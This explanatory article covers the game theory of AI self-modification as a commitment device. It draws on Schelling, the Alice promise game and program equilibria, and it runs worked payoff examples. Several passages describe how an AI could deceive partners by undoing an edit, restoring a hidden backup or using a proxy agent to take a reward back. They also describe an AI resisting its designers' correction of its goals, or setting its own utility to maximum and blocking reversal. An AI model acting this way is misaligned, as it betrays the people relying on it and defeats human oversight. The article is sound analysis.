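# Irreversible self-modification and the credibility of AI commitments

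## What does it mean to commit by rewriting oneself?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step an agent takes now that changes what it will later choose to do. Examples include a signed contract and a deposit that a tenant loses by leaving early. A commitment is credible when the other party believes, with good reason, that the agent will carry it out.

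An artificial intelligence (AI) that can edit its own code could commit in a way that people can't, by making a promise and then turning itself into an agent that keeps it. Writers on AI have discussed this possibility since about 2008, and it seems to give such systems an unusual power to make credible promises and threats. But the change has to last. If the AI can restore its old code when the time comes to keep the promise, its commitment is no more credible than a person's word.

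### Why fewer options can be better

An extra option can hurt an agent when others know about it, even though the agent could ignore it. The economist Thomas Schelling showed this in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which looked at deals that both sides would rather strike than lose, and in which a better price for one is a worse price for the other. Each side would eventually give way to save the deal, and each knows this of the other, so neither can logically hold firm at any price in the range both would accept. Schelling's answer was that a bargainer can win by destroying his own ability to give way, a tactic he described as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

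His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows that he would. Suppose instead that the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or keep the house.

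Schelling saw that the seller can undo this arrangement by offering the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. A sale at that price would leave the third party with nothing from the bet, so the third party has good reason to accept, and the buyer is then free to pay more. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel, because the seller would have to find and persuade all of them. A commitment can therefore be real when the buyer makes it and still be worth little if someone can cancel it cheaply.

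The best-known illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race toward each other. The one who swerves loses, and if neither swerves both die. Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight, so the game has two stable outcomes and its rules favour neither. If one driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, the game shifts to the outcome that favours that driver, as Collins explains in *Strategic moves and commitment*. The South China Morning Post's *Thomas Schelling, master of game theory, saved world from nuclear apocalypse* credits the trick to Schelling. The closest case in his *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), however, is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop, which forces the other driver to yield if that driver realises it.

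Both versions work by leaving the other driver with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the crash. The first driver must really have lost control, and the second must know it. A driver with a spare wheel under the seat may look as if he has given up control, but he can still steer.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. This right is in effect the power to make a promise, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could hold to its debts. Without such an arrangement, people can fail to reach deals that both sides want. Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly swear never to inform on him, but they may find no way to make the oath binding.

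Game theorists had mostly overlooked such difficulties. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) recounts that the cooperative models popular when Schelling wrote assumed that players could commit. He adds that Schelling's book helped lead John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who later built much of modern game theory, to study who can commit to what.

### A promise to Alice

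*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents the problem as a game between an AI and a person named Alice. The AI gains if Alice plays Nice, and it has promised to reward her for doing so. Alice moves first, playing either Nice or Mean, and the AI then decides whether to give the reward. The paper describes the game in words, so the numbers below are illustrative values that fit its description.

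| What happens | AI's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice, the AI pays the reward | 6 | 4 |
| Alice plays Nice, the AI keeps the reward | 10 | -5 |

The game can be solved by working backward from the last move. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI gets 6 if it pays and 10 if it does not, so it does not pay. The difference of 4 is its temptation, the amount it would gain by breaking its word when the time comes to keep it. Alice can work this out too, so she expects -5 from Nice and 0 from Mean, and she plays Mean. Both end with 0, although a kept promise would have given the AI 6 and Alice 4.

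The promise fails because the AI has the option to keep the reward, even though everyone is well informed and the AI may have been sincere when it made the promise. Without the last row of the table, the AI can only pay the reward, so Alice plays Nice. The AI's payoff then rises from 0 to 6, even though the removed row contains its highest payoff.

Threats have the same problem. The AI says it will punish Alice if she plays Mean, but she ignores the threat because punishing her afterward would only leave the AI worse off. If the AI could bind itself to punish her, Alice would play Nice, and the AI would never have to do so.

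Promises and threats differ in a way that affects how long a commitment can last. Alice wants the AI to keep its promise, so she has no reason to help it escape. But Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, both parties would like to undo the commitment, even if they cannot agree on how, because carrying it out hurts them both.

Reputation can sometimes substitute for a binding promise. An AI that expects to deal with many Alices may pay this one to keep the trust of the rest. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, because the AI may gain more from a single betrayal than from all the later trust. They add that an AI able to rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation, since after cheating it could make itself trustworthy and win new partners. Others should then put less weight on its reputation. And if everyone knows that the AI could make itself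 honest, its failure to do so starts to look like evidence that it is untrustworthy.

### The rewrite as a remedy

An agent modifies itself when it changes its own code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), goals or rules for choosing. In Alice's game, the AI could edit its utility function, the formal statement of what it values, before Alice moves, so that breaking a promise to her carries a penalty of 5. If she then plays Nice, the AI gets 6 for paying and 10 - 5 = 5 for not paying, so it pays. Any penalty above 4 has this effect. Alice has seen the edit, so she plays Nice and receives 4. The AI receives 6, which is also its payoff under the old utility function, compared with 0 if it had not made the edit.

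Alice doesn't need to be certain that the AI will pay. If she thinks it will pay with probability q, Nice is worth 4q - 5(1 - q) = 9q - 5 to her, which beats Mean when q exceeds 5/9. The total chance that the AI won't pay must therefore be less than 4/9, and that total includes the chance that the edit is a sham or that a copy of the old agent will take over.

An AI might change its utility function or modify itself in other ways, and these options differ in how much they alter its behaviour.

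The narrowest form of self-rewriting changes a single planned action. The AI replaces the step where it would decide about Alice's reward with an instruction to pay her. This is the closest match to the missing steering wheel. It leaves the rest of the agent unchanged and is probably the easiest change for Alice to check, but it doesn't make the AI's next promise more credible.

A rule covers more cases. The AI could adopt the policy of paying whatever it has promised, but it would then have to decide what counts as a promise and whether Alice really played Nice. Schelling warned of this problem with threats, where any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment, and he advised leaving as little as possible to later judgment.

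An AI that gives itself a new utility function still weighs its options, but with different weights, so it can cope with situations that no one wrote a rule for. However, a finite penalty for breaking a promise only deters the AI when the gain from breaking it is smaller than the penalty. A penalty of 5 would stop the AI from breaking a promise for a gain of 4, but not for a gain of 20.

Finally, the AI could keep its goals but change its decision procedure, which selects an action based on its information and goals. An agent that chooses the best available act at each moment will cheat Alice, while an agent with the same goals that chooses the best plan at the outset and carries it out will pay her. Philosophers disagree about which procedure a fully rational agent would use. Miller and colleagues think this dispute is likely to matter for cases such as blackmail, but they leave it aside.

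In a real system these may be hard to tell apart. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro said in a 2008 talk that the first such systems may hold their goals only implicitly, somewhere in an algorithm. An AI built that way would have no separate utility function to edit.

### From Omohundro to Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström

The remedy seems odd at first because Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed in conference proceedings in 2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from change. A system that wants to play chess will judge a proposed new goal by how much chess would result, so it will nearly always keep its current goal.

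He allowed three exceptions in the 2008 talk, whose transcript appeared as Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He called two of them obscure or unlikely: a system whose goal refers to its own utility function, and a system for which storing the function takes up too much space. He credited the third to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict could add to its utility function a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then show the new function to its opponent. Seeing that the agent would now truly want revenge, the opponent may decide not to attack. In a passage of the paper that Miller and colleagues quote, Omohundro added that the opponent must believe what the agent reveals, which brings further complications.

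Miller and colleagues built their article on that third exception. They extended it from revenge to promises, negotiation and resistance to blackmail, and gave three conditions that should cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function:

1. The AI expects to do better after the change, as measured by its old utility function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

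They think the first condition is probably both necessary and sufficient, and expect that it will usually hold only where the other two do. An AI so powerful that nobody could help or hinder it would have no reason to change itself. Neither would an AI whose internals nobody could inspect, because the change would not affect anyone's behaviour.

The first condition can look like a contradiction, because if the new function leads to behaviour that scores better by the old one, the AI could seemingly adopt that behaviour and keep the old function. Their reply is that sometimes changing the function is itself part of the best behaviour. They imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything the agent cares about unless its utility function changes. The villain reads the function directly, so the agent can't satisfy the villain through good conduct alone. Similarly, Alice responds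 to what she expects the AI to do after she has moved, and an AI that merely intends to pay still has its old reasons not to.

### The assumption that programs are final

The three conditions cover the moment of the change but not what happens afterwards, which a related body of theory settles by assumption. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which players choose computer programs instead of moves. Each player submits a program, a computer runs them all, and each program can read the others as text.

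Tennenholtz began with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program compares its own text with the text of the other player's program, cooperates if they match, and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits a different program meets defection and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is worse than the payoff from mutual cooperation, so neither gains by switching. He also proved more generally that any outcome can be sustained by some set of programs if it gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player down to.

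The AI submits a program that pays whenever Alice plays Nice. She reads it and plays Nice.

Tennenholtz never says that a submitted program is final, but his argument depends on it. If a player could submit the matching program, let the other program read it, and then swap in one that defects, that player would get the highest payoff in the game and leave the other with the lowest. Expecting this, neither player would rely on the match. The only deviation Tennenholtz considers is submitting a different program at the start, which the other program will notice. He also assumes that the players' chosen strategies go into effect, though he remarks that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry them out.

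*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a later paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, also uses program games to model AI agents and commitments. Tennenholtz's equilibria are brittle because a program that behaves identically but has different text fails the match. The programs in the later paper simulate the opponent instead of comparing text, which makes cooperation less vulnerable to differences in wording. But if the owner later replaces the program, simulating it is no better a guide to what the agent will do than reading it.

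An AI that rewrites itself is in a weaker position than Tennenholtz's players, because it hands its program to no one and still has the access that let it make the first edit. Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that a simple lock would help. In the talk where he described the taste for retribution, he considered giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code. He expected a capable system to treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to run the altered program for it.

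## Why does a rewrite that can be undone fail to bind?

An AI that has edited itself once can usually edit itself again, so Alice's game needs one more move. The AI adds the penalty for breaking its promise, and Alice sees the edit and plays Nice. Then, before the AI decides about the reward, it can change back to its old utility function.

Suppose the AI can undo its edit without penalty. Once Alice has played Nice, the AI can leave the edit in place and pay her, or it can undo the edit and keep the reward. By its old utility function, the first is worth 6 and the second is worth 10, so it undoes the edit. Alice foresees this and plays Mean, so both end with 0, as they did when the AI could not edit itself. The edit was genuine and Alice saw it, but it did not bind the AI because the AI could undo it after she played.

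This calculation scores outcomes by the old utility function. An AI whose goals have really changed may not want to change them back, but Alice also has to consider whether the old AI left something behind to restore the old ones. Miller and colleagues open their article with a story about an AI that once cared only about making paperclips but has changed its goals to include human welfare. Much later, when it is strong enough to do as it likes, it worries that its former self planted a "switch-back mechanism" that will restore the old goals automatically. It doesn't remember planting one, but its former self could have falsified its memories, so it spends a great deal of computing power searching its code. It even considers destroying itself, but decides that the odds of a switch-back are too low to justify that. Alice can't search the AI's code from the inside, so she is in a worse position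 to rule the mechanism out.

### How much must reversal cost?

Now suppose that changing back lowers the AI's payoff by c. The loss could come from money spent, computing time, delay or the risk of damaging itself. Changing back and keeping the reward is then worth 10 - c, while leaving the edit alone is still worth 6, so the AI leaves the edit alone if c is greater than 4. That 4 is the temptation, g, so in general a rewrite binds when c > g.

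With a reversal cost of 1, the AI would change back, so Alice plays Mean and the AI gets 0. With a reversal cost of 5, the AI would pay the reward, so Alice plays Nice and the AI gets 6. The higher reversal cost makes the AI better off, even though the AI never incurs it.

Making the penalty in the edited utility function larger doesn't help. The AI could give itself a penalty of a million for breaking a promise, but if deleting the penalty lowers its utility by 1, the rewrite protects Alice only against temptations smaller than 1. The AI can cheat by suffering the penalty or by removing it, and it will choose whichever loses it less utility.

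An attempt to change back might also fail. Suppose the AI spends c on an attempt that succeeds with probability p, and that a failed attempt leaves the edit in place, so that the AI then pays Alice as promised. The attempt is worth

10p + 6(1 - p) - c = 6 + 4p - c.

Trying to undo the rewrite has an expected payoff above 6 when 4p > c, so the rewrite binds only if c > 4p, or in general c > pg. If the lock gives way half the time, c must exceed 2 per attempt. If it gives way one time in ten, c need only exceed 0.4.

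The AI may try more than once. A failed attempt leaves everything as it was, so if the first attempt was worth making, the next one is too. An AI that keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average and loses c/p on them. The condition c > pg therefore means that the average loss from getting through the lock must exceed the temptation. If a lock resists nine attempts in ten and the AI loses 0.3 per attempt, getting through takes a loss of about 3, which is less than the temptation of 4, so the lock does not bind. If c is zero, only a lock that never gives way will bind.

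Alice may not need that much. If the AI has one free attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success, it will certainly try, but she still plays Nice because she accepts any risk of betrayal below 4/9. She also plays Nice when the AI has five free attempts, which raise the risk to about 0.41, but she plays Mean when it has six, which raise it to about 0.47. So limiting the number of attempts can protect her even when the lock is imperfect.

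Punishing failed attempts also helps. If the AI loses an extra f each time it fails, the rewrite binds when c + (1 - p)f > pg. For the one-in-ten lock with c = 0, an f of 0.5 is enough, since the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the expected gain is 0.4. An alarm that alerts someone who can penalise the AI may therefore be more useful than a stronger lock.

Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree Alice needs depends on the stakes. A reversal cost of 10 secures a promise when the temptation to break it is 4. If the stakes triple, the temptation rises to 12, and the AI changes back even though the reversal cost is still 10.

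The AI could also make several promises at once. A single reversal would bring back the old agent for all of them, and the AI would lose 10 only once. If each promise has a temptation of 4, changing back would gain the AI 8 if it had made two promises and 12 if it had made three. The third promise makes the first two unreliable too, so each person who relies on the AI needs to know roughly how much it has promised to everyone else.

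### Commitments that cost something to revoke

Economists have studied the same problem in bargaining, where commitments are seldom absolute. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, takes up Schelling's example of union officials who stir up their members before wage talks. If the officials convince the members that the employer could pay $2, they can still accept $1.60, but they may lose their positions for doing so. Muthoo concludes that the tactic strengthens a bargainer if and only if backing down would hurt that bargainer enough. He adds that when both sides use it, and backing down would badly hurt both, they risk a stalemate.

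Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, had already modelled the idea mathematically. Two bargainers simultaneously announce the share of a cake that they want. Either can later settle for less, at a cost that grows with the amount given up. When the announcements clash, Muthoo assumes that the bargainers settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains, net of the costs of backing down. Under certain assumptions about those costs, the game has a single equilibrium, a pair of announcements that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. In that equilibrium, a bargainer's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking, the added cost of giving up a little more of what it announced.

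Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, presents a variant that is easier to work through by hand. It keeps the known, rising costs but drops the assumed compromise. If the demands add up to more than the whole, each side must choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. If both stick, both get nothing.

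Suppose an AI and a firm are dividing 100, and each gets nothing if they don't agree. The AI loses 3 for each unit it accepts below its demand, perhaps because its edit is hard to undo, and the firm loses 1. If the AI demands 70 and the firm demands 50, their demands exceed the total by 20. The AI would end with 50 - 60 = -10 if it accepted the 50 left by the firm's demand, so it refuses. The firm gives way, because accepting the remaining 30 leaves it with 30 - 20 = 10. It would have done better to demand 30 at the start, because it would have kept all of it.

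The AI sticks to its demand here for the same reason it would keep its promise to Alice. The 50 it would gain by backing down is less than the 60 it would lose.

But the AI can also ask for too much. If it demands 90 and the firm demands 25, they are 15 over. The AI's demand leaves the firm only 10, so the firm would end with 10 - 15 = -5 by accepting, and this time it sticks. The AI gives way and ends with 75 - 45 = 30, though it would have got 75 by demanding 75. Dutta's formula puts the AI's equilibrium share between 60 and 80. If both sides lost 1 per unit, the range would be a third to two thirds. If the original costs were ten times higher, at 30 and 10, the range would narrow to about 73 to 76, close to a 3 to 1 split, the ratio of the costs.

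In both models, each side knows what it would lose by backing down. An AI that has just rewritten itself might not know how well the rewrite will hold, so its situation is closer to the one in the earliest formal model of the subject, Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In Dutta's account of that model, the bargainers make their demands before they know what they would lose by backing down. Each then learns its own loss but not the other's, and decides whether to concede. Crawford found that such bargaining can end with no deal, even though both sides are rational and a deal would benefit both.

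Dutta re-derived the result in a simple case, where each side's cost of retreating is zero with probability 1 - q and more than the whole pie with probability q. Disagreement is then always possible in equilibrium, and it is unavoidable when q is below one half. Suppose q = 0.3 and one side demands nearly everything instead of an even split of 100. With probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, only its own cost is high, so the other side gives way and it gains almost 50. With probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, both costs are high, neither side can give way, and it loses 50. If its own cost is zero, it can retreat at no cost to the 50 that the other side left. The larger demand is therefore a gain on average whenever 1 - q exceeds q, which means q is below one half. Both sides have this incentive to demand too much, and sometimes neither can retreat.

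Two AIs that each edited themselves to hold out for a large share, without knowing how firm the edits were, would be taking the same gamble. But Dutta also examined a case where both sides faced the same cost, which could take any value in a range. Each side learned the cost, with slight error, before choosing, and disagreement no longer occurred in equilibrium. A higher demand makes it harder for the opponent to concede, so each side wants to make the smaller demand.

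None of these models explains who gets to commit first. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) describes a game in which players announce what they intend to do on a fixed future date. They can change their announcements as often as they like, but each change costs more the later they make it. Commitment therefore builds up gradually until, near the deadline, changing costs more than anyone could gain and all announcements become final.

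Their numerical example has an established firm and a possible entrant to its market. If the entrant comes in and the firm fights, the firm gets 2 and the entrant loses 10. If the entrant comes in and the firm doesn't fight, the firm gets 5 and the entrant gets 3. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0, and the firm gets 10 if it prepared to fight or 12 if it didn't. Time runs from 0 to 20, and changing one's mind at time t costs t.

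Working backward shows that an entrant who faces a fight will retreat at any time up to 10, since retreating saves it 10. Just before time 5, a firm facing entry would still gain by switching to fighting, because the entrant would then leave, raising the firm's payoff from 5 to 10 at a cost of just under 5. The entrant could not wait for the firm to back down, because giving up the fight would gain the firm only 3, less than the cost of another change. The entrant foresees this and never enters, so the firm gets 12 without preparing to fight.

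When switching costs are equal, as in this example, the side that would gain less by backing down becomes committed first. Caruana and Einav also proved that, for two players with two actions each, the outcome almost never depends on who moves when, if both can move often enough.

In another of their games, a player benefits from a position and then abandons it. One action is better for the player whatever its opponent does, but the player starts with the worse one, waits until the opponent would lose by changing course, and then switches. The late switch reduces its payoff by 7, from 13 to 6, but it would have got only 1 by playing the better action throughout. Alice is vulnerable in a similar way, because she cannot take Nice back once she has played it.

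Caruana and Einav also mention an older criticism by the economist Kenneth Judd of theories in which a firm keeps rivals out by filling a market with its own products. Judd pointed out that high entry costs do not make this strategy credible unless exit costs are also high. Similarly, an AI might spend a year and a fortune retraining itself to be honest, and Alice might be impressed, but that money is gone whether or not the AI cheats her, so only the cost of undoing the retraining can make its commitment credible.

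The assumption that reversal gets harder over time suits factories and contracts better than it suits an AI that is becoming more capable. Such an AI may be able to easily undo an edit next year that it could not undo when it made the promise. If Alice has to wait long for her reward, what matters to her is how hard the edit will be to undo on the day the reward is due.

### Must the lock be outside the agent?

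The philosopher Jon Elster studied self-binding through the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) set out five conditions for an act to count as self-binding, and Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) lists and discusses them. The AI's edit easily meets three of the five.

| Elster's condition | The AI's edit |
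|---|---|
| The agent makes one choice now in order to make another choice more likely later | Met: the AI edits itself so that it will pay Alice |
| If the act changes the agent's later options, the new set must not contain the whole of the old one | Met only if the AI cannot change back |
| The act must set up a causal process in the external world | Open to dispute |
| The choice now must meet less resistance than the later choice would have met without it | Met: the edit benefits the AI, while paying Alice without it would cost the AI 4 |
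| The agent must do something, not merely leave something undone | Met |

The condition about options is the free-reversal problem in other words. If the AI can change back, it can still do everything it could do before the edit by undoing the edit first. Rothwell takes Elster to require some irreversibility, and illustrates this with a person who abuses prescription drugs. Leaving the pills in another room doesn't bind the person, who can always fetch them. Asking the pharmacist to hand out a few at a time comes closer to binding.

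The requirement of an external process bears more directly on an AI. Elster used it to exclude what he called "decisions to decide", such as a smoker's resolution to be stronger next time. People bind themselves because they know their will is weak, so it would be irrational to rely on that will to hold them. They have to place their will for a while in some structure outside themselves.

On a strict reading, an AI that edits its own code has bound nothing, because the change is internal. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) considers an AI whose future self will weigh one period against another in a way its present self objects to. The AI could treat its future selves as other agents and edit its utility function so that they discount each period as its present self would want. A smoker who resolves to quit still craves cigarettes, but this AI would no longer have the preference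 that worried it. Elster distrusts inner measures because he expects the old desire to win again, and that reason doesn't apply to an edit that has removed the desire.

Removing a desire binds an AI only if the AI can't put the desire back. The rope held Ulysses because he couldn't untie it and his crew, with their ears plugged, were not under the Sirens' spell. An AI's weights sit in computer storage, which is as much a part of the external world as a rope, but changing them doesn't bind the AI if it can write to that storage and reverse the change. An edit to the AI's own code could bind it if the AI had lost the access or the knowledge needed to undo the edit. The useful part of Elster's condition is therefore about control, and the boundary between inside and outside is only a rough guide to that.

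Rothwell also reports a different difficulty, raised by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A drinker gives his car keys to a friend and asks him not to return them before morning. This seems to be a clear case of self-binding, even though no causal mechanism keeps the drinker from driving. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgement and his willingness to keep his word at midnight, neither of which the drinker fully controls. An AI that gives a company the sole power to edit its weights is in the same position. It may be well bound, but that depends on how firmly the company keeps to the arrangement.

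By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to doubt that constitutions can bind the societies that adopt them at all. Rothwell traces a related worry to James Madison, who warned in the *Federalist Papers* against relying on "parchment barriers". A written limit on power does nothing unless someone defends it. A line in an AI's code that forbids changes to the code has the same weakness if the AI can delete the line.

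### Four ways back

An AI can return to its old behaviour in at least four ways without deleting anything that Alice has seen. They differ in the resources they require and in what would prevent them.

- Rewriting: the AI uses its access to its own code or weights to write the old procedure back. In Alice's game this means removing one penalty term, which is trivial if the AI has kept a record of the change.
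- Restoring a copy: the AI, or a mechanism that the old AI hid, loads a saved version of the old agent. The cost is little more than that of loading a file, and the edited AI need not know that the copy exists.
- Rebuilding: no copy survives, but the AI knows enough about its former self to construct it again, for example by retraining on records of its past behaviour. The cost depends on how much it remembers and how much computing power it can get.
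- Acting through another agent: the AI leaves its edit alone and pays Alice, while a second agent that it has built, hired or persuaded takes the reward back from her. This is the route that Omohundro foresaw.

In the condition c > g, the reversal cost c is the cost of the AI's cheapest way out of the commitment. Suppose that rewriting itself again would cost the AI 50, rebuilding 30 and acting through another agent 20, but that it can load an old backup for 1. Its reversal cost is then 1, and Alice needs a reversal cost above 4, so she should play Mean. Even if the AI spends heavily to raise the cost of rewriting from 50 to 500, she should still play Mean. Deleting the backup would raise the reversal cost to 20, if it were the only one.

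## Would the rewritten agent want to change back?

Each of the four ways back requires an agent that wants to go back, unless the old AI planted a mechanism that works by itself. If the AI no longer wants the reward that it promised to Alice, it has no reason to take any of them, even if all four are easy. Someone who has lost the taste for cigarettes can safely keep a packet in the house. So perhaps a rewrite does not need to be irreversible, and an AI can bind itself just by changing what it wants. How well this objection works depends on which part of itself the AI has rewritten.

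### Rules and goals

Suppose the AI keeps its old goals and adds a rule that it must pay whatever it has promised. Alice sees the rule and plays Nice. The AI can now reconsider the rule, but it can judge it only by its old goals. By those goals it still gains 4 by keeping the reward, so it deletes the rule. An instruction that replaces a single planned action fails in the same way. The AI had a reason to want the rule before Alice moved, and it would still have one if other people were watching and would react to the rule's removal. It has no reason to keep the rule once nobody's behaviour depends on it. A second rule against deleting the first doesn't obviously help, because the AI can delete both.

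Now suppose the AI has changed its utility function instead, so that breaking its promise carries a penalty of 5. It can freely delete the penalty, but it has to make that decision with its current utility function. If it deleted the penalty, it would go on to keep the reward, which is worth 10 - 5 = 5 under its current function. Leaving the penalty in place and paying is worth 6, so the AI does that. Similarly, a parent would refuse a pill that ends all concern for their children, even though it might make life easier, because of that concern.

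The size of the penalty now matters again because the AI ranks outcomes by its new goals. A larger penalty therefore protects Alice against larger temptations.

The new utility function protects Alice only against what the penalty covers, though. If the penalty applies only when the AI itself fails to pay, the AI could pay Alice and then have a second agent take the reward back. If that costs 1, the new utility function values the result at 10 - 1 = 9, which is more than 6. The AI would want to do this, and to keep the utility function that allows it.

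### When agents preserve their goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's informal argument for goal preservation and looks for the cases where it fails. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) or utility function it will have at the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates what a real system could do by letting the agent make any change at any time, because an agent that leaves its goals alone with that much freedom will also leave them alone with less.

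What the agent does with this freedom depends on how it values a change. A "realistic" agent predicts that its changed self will act on the change, and it scores the results with its present utility function u:

value of an action = E[u(what happens now) + γ × (value of what the changed agent will do next)]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later events less weight. The formula also uses u to value later events, even if the agent has replaced u by then. A "hedonistic" agent instead scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that it will keep behaving as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.

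The difference shows up in Alice's game once she has played Nice, with the penalty of 5 in place and deletion free.

| How the AI values a change | Leave the penalty and pay | Delete the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 6 | 10 - 5 = 5 | Alice gets her reward |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | The AI deletes the penalty and keeps the reward |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6, since it expects to pay anyway | Either; if it deletes the penalty, it then keeps the reward |

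The hedonistic agent would go further. Everitt and colleagues proved that it can do no better than adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score. In their example, an AI tasked with winning at chess finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1. It then has no interest in chess and only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility function back.

For the realistic agent, they proved that if its first policy is optimal, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers handing over to a version that would choose a worse action than the current version after some possible observation. The model gives every observation some probability, so the handover would lower the agent's expected value, and an optimal agent will not make it. The version that does take over is therefore as good as the first by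 the original standard, and the same reasoning applies to every later handover.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster with the same behaviour. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that is indifferent between two versions of itself can pick either and still behave as well by the original standard. Hibbard had proved an earlier version of this result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but it applied to agents that change themselves only when they gain by it.

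To use the theorem, Alice should treat the edited utility function as the original one and ask whether the edited AI would abandon it. The answer depends on some strong assumptions, including that the world responds to what the agent does but never to how the agent has changed itself. Alice breaks this assumption by playing Nice because she has seen the edit, which is why the theorem doesn't rule out the edit in the first place. After she has moved, the assumption is reasonable if nobody else is watching, and the theorem then gives her a good reason to expect payment. But the theorem no longer applies if another party turns up who cares about the AI's utility function.

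The agent must also foresee how each change will affect its behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. It must choose exactly the best action, because an agent that only comes close may accept a slightly worse version of itself, which then accepts a worse one again, and in the worst case the losses grow exponentially. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and it leaves out changes that somebody else makes to the agent. If the designers got the agent's goals wrong and try to correct them, the realistic agent will resist.

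Real systems may not evaluate changes in the realistic way. Everitt and colleagues warn that common methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could lead to hedonistic agents. A system might also keep its goals only because it has never examined them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, call a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. They describe how a property without this stability could survive for a while and then disappear. An agent that is good at long tasks learns to drop a plan that isn't working and to reconsider the larger plan behind it. If it does this at every level, it will eventually reconsider its highest goal and may drop that too.

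They tested parts of this process on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, they told the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring, chose equations for which factoring wouldn't work, and recorded when the models switched to the general formula. They also interrupted the models to ask whether they should switch, to see how closely switching was tied to reconsidering the plan. Another experiment tested for circular preferences. The tendency to reconsider and the instability of preferences both increased with scale and capability. These models are long out of date, and neither had edited its own goals, so the experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how any current system would treat a promise. The worrying case for Alice is an AI that pays small rewards out of habit and questions the habit only when the reward is large.

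### Two willing steps from paperclips to their opposite

The exception for watching parties can take an agent far from its original goals. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants only paperclips and meets another that wants only thumbtacks. So that they can trust each other, both change their utility functions to give each product half weight. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals. The paper gives no figures, but those below fit the story. U1 is the number of paperclips, U2 is the average of paperclips and thumbtacks, and U3 is thumbtacks minus paperclips.

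| What happens | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by U1 | Value by U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Alliance, both adopt U2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| War with the third AI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All three hold U3 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The paperclip maximiser joins the alliance because 60 is better than 40 under U1. When the third AI makes its threat, the paperclip maximiser has U2, under which surrender is worth 50 and war is worth 10, so it adopts U3 and becomes an enemy of paperclips. It agreed to both changes, and each was an improvement under the utility function it had at the time. Under U1, the second change was a disaster, because even the war would have left 10 paperclips.

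Miller and colleagues propose that when the AI moves from U1 to U2, it also give itself an enormous penalty for any later change that would lower its expected utility as measured by U1. It would then refuse U3 and fight. If it adds a similar clause each time it changes, it will accept only changes that don't lower its expected utility under any of its past utility functions. This safeguard leaves the AI with 10 instead of 50 as measured by U2, although a third AI that could read the clause might see no point in making the threat.

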